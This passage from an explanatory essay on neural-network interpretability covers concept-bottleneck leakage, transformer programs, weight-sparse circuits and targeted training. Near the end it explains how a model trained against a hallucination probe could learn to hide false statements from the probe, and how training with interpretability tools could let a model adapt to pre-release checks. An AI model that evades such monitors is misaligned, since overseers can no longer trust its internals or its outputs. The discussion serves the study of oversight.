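where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Ĉ_i is the network's value for a concept, C_i is the true value and Y is the answer. For the blurred ants, the right side is zero and the left side is one bit. In the other form, the value for one concept carries information about another concept.

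### The experiments that found leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, narrowed the X-ray bottleneck to a single concept. The true value of one concept predicts the grade poorly, with a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80 depending on the concept. Joint networks with the same single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten. The single number, whether labelled "bone spur" or any other concept, therefore carried most of the information the network needed to predict the grade.

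Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each concept in the bird networks. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg colour" did not depend particularly on the leg. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, such maps can be unreliable. The labels may also have contributed to the problem. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network could predict leg colour by recognising the species.

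In these tests, independent and sequential training did roughly as well as the true concepts would allow. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that sequential training leaks too, even though g learns the concepts before f learns the task. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both were false for every remaining image, so f should have had only a 50% chance of telling odd digits from even, but it was right 69% of the time.

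Training did not reward g for this. It happens because g outputs probabilities, and any graded value carries some information about where an input lies relative to the concept's boundary. A handwritten 9 tends to look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so g usually gives it a slightly higher probability for "is a 4", and f can use such differences to sort the digits.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had labels for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues scored the models by how often they ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A model given only the true values of the two labelled concepts can score at most 87.5%, but the jointly trained network scored 99.9% because it had also encoded the third number in its values for those two concepts.

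### Remedies and what they cost

Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot did not reliably represent it, and the labelled values stayed impure. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated did not work either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry a lot of information about each other.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before f receives it removes the difference between 0.98 and 0.99. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the answer. A network using graded values was highly accurate, which only leakage could explain, and rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. But rounding works less well with many concepts. Ten yes-or-no values allow 1,024 combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that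 a modest number of meaningless random concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about a digit.

Removing leakage reduces accuracy most when the list of concepts is incomplete, which is normal outside carefully chosen benchmarks. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird-identification networks with only 22 attributes. An independently trained network, which leaks little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A network with the same 22 attributes and 500 additional unlabelled values identified 73.3%.

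Such side channels usually make correction useless, because f learns to rely on the unlabelled values and ignore the named ones. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this with a penalty. During training, the true concepts replace the predicted ones, and f has to give the right answer from these and whatever else the bottleneck contains:

L_int = average of L_answer(f(g(x) with the true concepts inserted), y).

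With a large weight on this term, corrections improved the answers again, and the network predicted the named attributes almost as accurately as the independent network did. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and leaves the information about each concept where a person would edit it.

He also argues that the leaky network uses the concepts in much the same way as a clean one. He compared the five largest weights in f for each species. The leaky network shared 4.3 of them with the independent network, about as many as two independent networks with different starting weights shared (4.45). Without the penalty, the leaky network shared only 2.0.

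This supports the claim that people can still steer the network through its concepts, but not the claim that they can read its reasons from those concepts. Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the extra 26 points of accuracy came largely from information outside the 22 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a clean network with too few concepts can't fully explain the species either. The clean network does have that limit, but a person can recompute its answer from the named values, which isn't possible for the leaky one.

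Measurements from 2025 also suggest that leakage persists in newer designs. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a whole vector, leaked substantially at every setting tested. Espinosa Zarlenga's results don't contradict this, since he counts these models among those that leak but still respond well to correction.

### Language models with named concepts

Concept bottlenecks need concept labels for every training example, which once limited them to small data sets. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models that match images with text have removed this limit for image data, because they can estimate whether a described concept is present. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes bottlenecks for language models that classify or generate text. The paper reports that these models handle data sets of more than 500,000 examples and are as accurate as the equivalent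 black-box model.

When a bottleneck model is as accurate as a standard network, the concepts may be sufficient for the task, or their values may carry information that their labels don't describe. The jointly trained X-ray networks came close to full accuracy even with a single concept.

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. It passes its internal vectors through a layer of concepts just before predicting tokens. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) says the model can trace any token it generates to the input context, concepts people can understand and the training data. A user can also suppress or amplify a concept without retraining the model.

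Guide Labs says that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs "within range of models trained on 2–7× more data". Models from other developers also differ in their data and architecture, so this comparison can't isolate how the concept layer affects the amount of training data needed. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the announcement of a technical report in June, also disputes the common view that interpretability reduces performance. It says that capability and interpretability both improved with scale across three orders of magnitude of training compute. Both could improve even if a plain model performed better at every size, so testing the claim requires comparing interpretable and plain models at equal compute.

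Whether the concepts account for the output is a separate question. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes a layer that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". But people chose only some of these concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands that the model was never explicitly trained to learn, including British spelling and broken Unicode characters. People named these afterwards, as they would name features found in any other network. The documentation Guide Labs published with the code also lists a "small correction term" beside the concepts. This term could be important despite its size, since a difference of 0.02 was enough to identify the ants.

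There is little independent evidence. In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader of the announcement suspected that training the model's activations to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts causally affecting its decisions, and asked for corrections. If the layer works as Guide Labs describes, the concepts do lie on the path to the output, and the greater risk is that their values also carry other information. Outsiders can study this by editing concepts in the released model. Testing the claims about cost is harder because Guide Labs did not release the training code.

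### Names and functions

The warning against trusting labels is much older than deep learning. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then took the names as evidence of what the parts did. He suggested that they call such a part G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

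In 2022, John Wentworth applied the same test to systems that people usually consider transparent. A textbook diagram of probabilities might link "season" to "rain" and "sprinkler", and both to "wet pavement". These labels make the diagram look easy to interpret, but replacing them with random strings would not change the calculations. Wentworth concluded that deep learning is no less interpretable than logic or probability, because the hard part in every case is connecting the system's internal symbols to things in the world.

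Concept bottlenecks partly answer this objection. Their labels come with training examples, which give them a measurable connection to the world that would remain if "bone spur" were replaced with a random string. The objection still applies to leakage, because the examples establish that a value tracks bone spurs but not that it tracks nothing else.

In 2024, two alignment researchers, Johannes Mayer and Steven Byrnes, argued about whether this matters for building a readable AI from scratch. Mayer wanted to design an algorithm with no unlabelled parameters that would then build a world model. He accepted that the world model would have many unlabelled parameters and be too large to read directly, but he thought someone who understood the algorithm could constrain what it builds, much as banning jumps between arbitrary lines makes any program easier to follow. He hoped such constraints could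 keep a system from reasoning about human psychology, or from modelling other minds so closely that the models became dangerous. He also thought Wentworth's conclusion was wrong, because a network that does modular arithmetic with Fourier transforms is clearly harder to understand than one line of ordinary code.

Byrnes replied that deep learning already fits Mayer's description, because people fully understand the code that trains and runs a network and only the learned contents are opaque. He considered modular arithmetic a misleading example because it needs no learned contents. A fairer example, he argued, would compare an image network of 100 million weights with 5 million lines of code containing a million meaningless variable names, and the code would be only slightly easier to understand. He also doubted that the format of a world model affects what matters most for safety, such as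 the difference between advising a person and manipulating one. He argued that an algorithm that can learn about cars from watching a street can learn about people in the same way.

The Sokoban network gives each of them some support. Its grid-shaped memory made the contents easier to read, but researchers still had to run experiments to learn what each channel stored. Researchers also try to make learned contents readable by constraining their form when they train sparse networks, which have few connections to trace.

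Byrnes also argued that success could do harm. He expected a design like Mayer's to need far less compute, possibly by orders of magnitude, so many more people could run a powerful AI and governments would find it harder to control. Faster learning could also leave less time between mediocre systems and dangerous ones. Mayer agreed about the first danger and said he would try very hard to keep the code from leaking. The argument applies only if the efficiency gain is large, because a saving as modest as that from Canon layers would hardly change who can afford to train a powerful model.

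### What follows for a goal slot

Leakage can occur only when a trained component writes the labelled values. In V-JEPA 2-AC, a person supplies the goal photograph and the predictor was never trained on goals, so training could not have added other information to the goal slot. The risk is greater in an agent that is trained end to end and infers its own goal from an instruction. Its goal slot might also encode facts about the situation that the planner relies on. Replacing the goal would then remove those facts, and the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to the new goal.

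An agent's goal can also lie partly outside the slot, as information about the species did in the bird networks with unlabelled side channels. Replacing what is in the slot would then have too little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty suggests inserting different goals during training and rewarding the agent only for pursuing the one in the slot. This could work well for goals like those in training. But Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can undermine corrections when conditions change, and people are most likely to need a new goal in conditions that training did not cover. The learned model in an agent like MuZero may also omit whatever did not affect its original reward.

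A goal slot can still be useful, because an impure label can provide some control. Most of the networks that Koh and colleagues tested improved when people corrected their concepts, including jointly trained ones that probably leaked. They could measure the improvement because radiologists had scored tens of thousands of X-rays, but nobody has a comparable set of correct values for a slot labelled "human values".

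## Limiting training to networks that people can read

A concept bottleneck labels one layer of a network and leaves the other layers hard to read. Some researchers instead restrict the whole network, so that training can only produce networks that people can follow. This is the constrained search described earlier, with readability as its aim. So far, it has either reduced accuracy or required a great deal of compute.

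### Transformers that convert to Python

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict a transformer so tightly that software can translate it into ordinary Python code after training. Nearly every part has to make a choice from a short list:

- Each position carries a set of named variables, such as its token and its place in the sequence. A component stores its result in a new variable instead of adding it to a shared vector.
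- An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. For each possible query it looks for exactly one key. It copies from the nearest position that matches, or from the first position if none does.
- Another kind of head counts the matching positions.
- Each fully connected layer is a look-up table with two inputs.

Only the final classifier, which adds up the evidence for each answer, keeps ordinary weights.

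Gradient descent can't make these choices directly, because there is nothing halfway between reading the token and reading the position. Friedman and colleagues therefore give every option i a trainable score φ_i. During training, a head uses a blend of all the options, with weights

y_i = exp((φ_i + n_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((φ_j + n_j)/τ),

where n_i is random noise that makes training try different options. The temperature τ falls from 3 to 0.01. Leaving out the noise, two options with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 58% and 42% when τ is 3, but the first gets over 99.99% when τ is 0.1. After training, the researchers keep only the highest-scoring option for each choice.

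In their demonstration task, letters and numbers alternate, and the network must give the number that followed the last letter when it appeared before. The answer to "a1b2b2a" is 1. A network with two layers of one head each made no errors on the test set. This is its program, shortened and with simpler names:

```
def head_1(my_position, other_position):
    if my_position == 2: return other_position == 1
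    if my_position == 3: return other_position == 2
    if my_position == 4: return other_position == 3
    # ... and so on up to position 8

def head_2(my_letter, copied_by_head_1):
    if my_letter == "a": return copied_by_head_1 == "a"
    if my_letter == "b": return copied_by_head_1 == "b"
    # ... and the same for "c" and "d"
```

Each function determines where its head may copy from. Position 0 holds a start marker, so the 1 in "a1b2b2a" is at position 2, where the first head copies the "a" before it. At the final "a", the second head attends to position 2, because the first head copied an "a" there, and copies the 1. Training has reproduced the previous-token head and the induction head, and anyone who reads Python can check them. In the full code, the first head mistakenly copies from position 0 instead of position 8 when it is at position 9, but this is harmless because the sequence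 ends there and no later position could use the result.

### Longer tasks and longer programs

Friedman and colleagues then trained programs on seven small tasks, such as sorting and checking brackets, with sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On five of the tasks, the best program got more than 99% of the output tokens right. Ordinary transformers still did better on most tasks. The exceptions were two counting tasks, where the programs' built-in counting heads probably helped. The transformers' lead grew as the tasks got harder. When the researchers doubled the length and the vocabulary from 8 to 16, both kinds of network got worse, but in the hardest setting the programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind.

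The main difficulty is the search, since people can write correct programs for many tasks that training fails to solve. Reversing a sequence, for example, takes two attention heads and one look-up table. With random starting scores, a network of that size got about 24% of the tokens right on sequences of length up to 16. Friedman and colleagues then set the starting scores for the attention heads and the table's inputs to match a handwritten solution. Training filled in the rest, and accuracy rose to 99.9% in two of three runs and 80.8% in the third. The heads had four choices to set, and leaving any one of three of them random reduced accuracy to between 14% and 44%. Structured initialisation can therefore help a constrained search succeed, but here it had to include most of the solution.

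Accuracy per token also makes the programs look better than they are. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) counts an answer as correct only if every token in it is correct. The table gives the best programs from the paper's standard training runs.

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs | 100.0% | 100.0% |
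| Sort | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Check two types of brackets | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Rank values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Add two numbers of one or two digits | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Even the perfect score for counting was misleading. Given seven copies of the number 4 as input, the program answered six at every position. The code showed that it counted seven correctly but that the classifier had no label for seven, because no training example had needed one. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the network from five random starts. All five networks then gave the right answer for each of the 335,922 possible inputs. Few neural networks are ever checked this completely, and the method depends on the inputs being short. For a harder counting task, the automatic checker needed about 100 minutes for sequences of length seven and hadn't finished after eight hours for length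 eight.

People could read every line of the larger programs and still not understand them. The programs that rank values by frequency have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could trace individual mistakes, such as a correct count that pushed the classifier towards a wrong answer, but they did not recover the whole algorithm.

Some accuracy is lost when the blends turn into definite choices. At one point in training, a network for addition got 90.5% of whole answers right while still blending options, but the program extracted at that point got the digits right in only 14.2% of cases. Adaptive Transformer Programs, an extension from 2025, makes this transition smoother and changes how attention handles position. In Lee and colleagues' implementation, the extension averaged 65.0% of tokens correct on frequency ranking, compared with 81.8% for the original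 method. They may not have reproduced its best settings, so this result is only weak evidence against the extension, but the extension did not provide an easy fix.

### Keeping only the largest weights

A less drastic constraint keeps the transformer's usual operations but removes most of its connections. Ordinary networks are hard to read partly because they seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Limiting each neuron to a few connections makes it harder for the network to spread concepts out this way.

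In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code in this way. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. For example, a matrix allowed two nonzero weights would go from 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. This moves θ to the nearest point of the allowed set C. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. The constraint tightened gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

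They also built in two parts that resemble ones in faster language models. One is a table of which token tends to follow which, so the few remaining weights don't have to store common pairs. The other, included in some models, is a set of learned attention sinks, which made the attention circuits cleaner.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still perform the task with all other parts held at their average activity. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with equal loss on ordinary code.

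One of these circuits decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 9 connections and works in two steps:

1. An early fully connected layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for either type of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark, copies its type to the end of the string, and raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

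Removing only this circuit from the full model made it much worse at the task, so the model needs these parts. The pruning test alone would not have shown this.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so long lists should cause errors. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. When Gao and colleagues made the lists longer, the full model began to close nested lists with too few brackets, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence for the explanation of the circuit than a neat diagram would be, and the shared error suggests that the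 two kinds of model solve the task in similar ways.

These are favourable examples. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They could only partly interpret the computation in the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights stays fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves the model. But Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

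A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of the same capability, both in training and in use. Its compute multiple is therefore 0.001 to 0.01, by far the worst of these cases. In image networks, Neyshabur's sparsity penalty raised accuracy because the remaining connections matched the structure of photographs. Researchers limit the connections in a language model so that people can read it, and nothing suggests that this limit matches the structure of text.

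Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else, and scattered weights don't form dense blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency and that nobody will train a leading model this way.

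Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained a new sparse model together with "bridges", small components that convert activity between the two models at every layer. When they changed the number that represents quotation type in the sparse model and converted that change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark where it should have produced a double one. A similar test on the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

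### Reading one weight at a time

The circuits describe what a few weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether a single weight has one describable role across all the text a model handles. The researchers set the weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

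The researchers tested a rule by removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it only where the rule applied. Restoring it there had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it only in the other places could undo at most 25%. The rule also had to pass reliably on ten samples of new text.

| Model | Weights forced to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model, Python code | About 99% | 15.0% |
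| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | None | 0.4% |

(The abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these results.)

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. Sparsity made a nonzero weight about six times as likely to have a simple rule, but about 90% of the nonzero weights still had none. Some of those weights may have roles that the rules can't express, since most rules concern a single token and none can track, for example, whether a string is still open. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

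Drori's models come from a 2026 post titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. An unfaithful circuit performs the task in isolation, but not in the way the full model does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest test of faithfulness, in which any part outside the circuit may take on values from unrelated text instead of staying at its average.

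### Updating only the parts that matter

People can also constrain the further training of an ordinary, already trained model so that it changes only the components that interpretability research has linked to a behaviour. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers that use findings about a model's internals to change it. The survey separates locating the responsible components from steering them, and counts targeted training as one way to steer.

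In its simplest form, each step becomes

θ ← θ − η m ⊙ ∇L(θ),

where m is 1 for the weights in the chosen components and 0 for all others. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and each accounts for about 0.16% of its weights, so training ten of them changes 1.6% of the model. This saves the memory that training would otherwise need for updating the remaining weights. It saves less computation, because every example still has to pass through the whole network, and the gradient has to travel back from the output to the lowest of the ten heads.

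The cases so far give reasons to doubt the assumption that the component responsible for a behaviour is also the best one to change. In the Sokoban network, strengthening only the channels known to hold the plan worked less well than strengthening all the filters that feed the memory. In the counting program, repairing the missing label may also not be enough. Lee and colleagues tested another network of the same design on every input, and it failed on 42 of them. Some of these involved counts of six, for which it did have a label, so repairing the label alone would not have fixed those errors.

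A fair test would compare training the chosen heads with training the same number of randomly selected heads on the same data. Without that control, a good result might only show that training a few heads is enough, regardless of which ones.

### Intentional design

In the February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes its own plans. The essay proposes controlling what a model learns from each training example. It rejects writing human concepts into a network by hand, and argues that this puts the approach "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson". Training would still find the solution, but people or another AI would choose which of the possible lessons the model takes from the data.

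A model trained on correct arithmetic written in the style of a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a long list, which people or language models can then label. The overlap between a feature and the training example's gradient, weighted by how active the feature is, estimates how much the example will strengthen or weaken that feature. In Goodfire's example, the gradient affected features for pirate speech, but also for encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

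The obvious next step is to remove the pirate direction u from the gradient g,

g′ = g − (g · u)u,

where u has length 1. Goodfire claims that this eventually fails if the data call for the concept, because the network finds another way to express it. The two-weight network shows how this can happen. Let both inputs be 1, so that the output is w₁ + w₂, and let this output measure how much the model talks like a pirate. The training text calls for an output of 1, and both weights start at 0. Ordinary training raises each weight to 0.5. If an engineer blocks all changes to w₁, training raises w₂ to 1 instead, and the output is the same. The block works only if it covers every direction that can produce the behaviour, and a large network has a great many. Leakage in concept bottlenecks has a similar cause, since training there also uses whatever route remains open.

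This argument explains why blocking one direction can fail, but not how quickly it will fail. A short period of training might end before the network finds another route. Goodfire says that other algorithms do let a model learn the arithmetic without the pirate speech, but the essay doesn't describe them or give any measurements.

The essay is more specific about reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Goodfire trains a probe to detect them and uses its output as a reward in reinforcement learning. If the probe read the model being trained, the model could learn to change its internal activity to avoid detection while still making false statements. The probe therefore reads a frozen copy of the model, which training can affect only through the text the copy is given. The model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy doesn't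 represent as false. Goodfire reports that the method remained effective over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe also still worked on the trained model. The essay gives no figures for this and describes the full study as forthcoming.

Goodfire also expects much better returns on compute, but it doesn't compare its method with ordinary training that uses the same amount of compute. Analysing the gradient of every example takes compute too, so the method is more efficient only if it saves more than this analysis uses.

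Unlike weight sparsity, this approach doesn't make the finished network easier to read, and it could make existing interpretability tools less trustworthy. Some people hope to use interpretability as an independent check on a model before its release. If training used the same tools, the model may have adapted to them. Goodfire suggests using lightweight tools during training and keeping different, more thorough ones for the final check. It acknowledges that this solution is hypothetical, and that the two sets of tools may share assumptions about how networks represent concepts.
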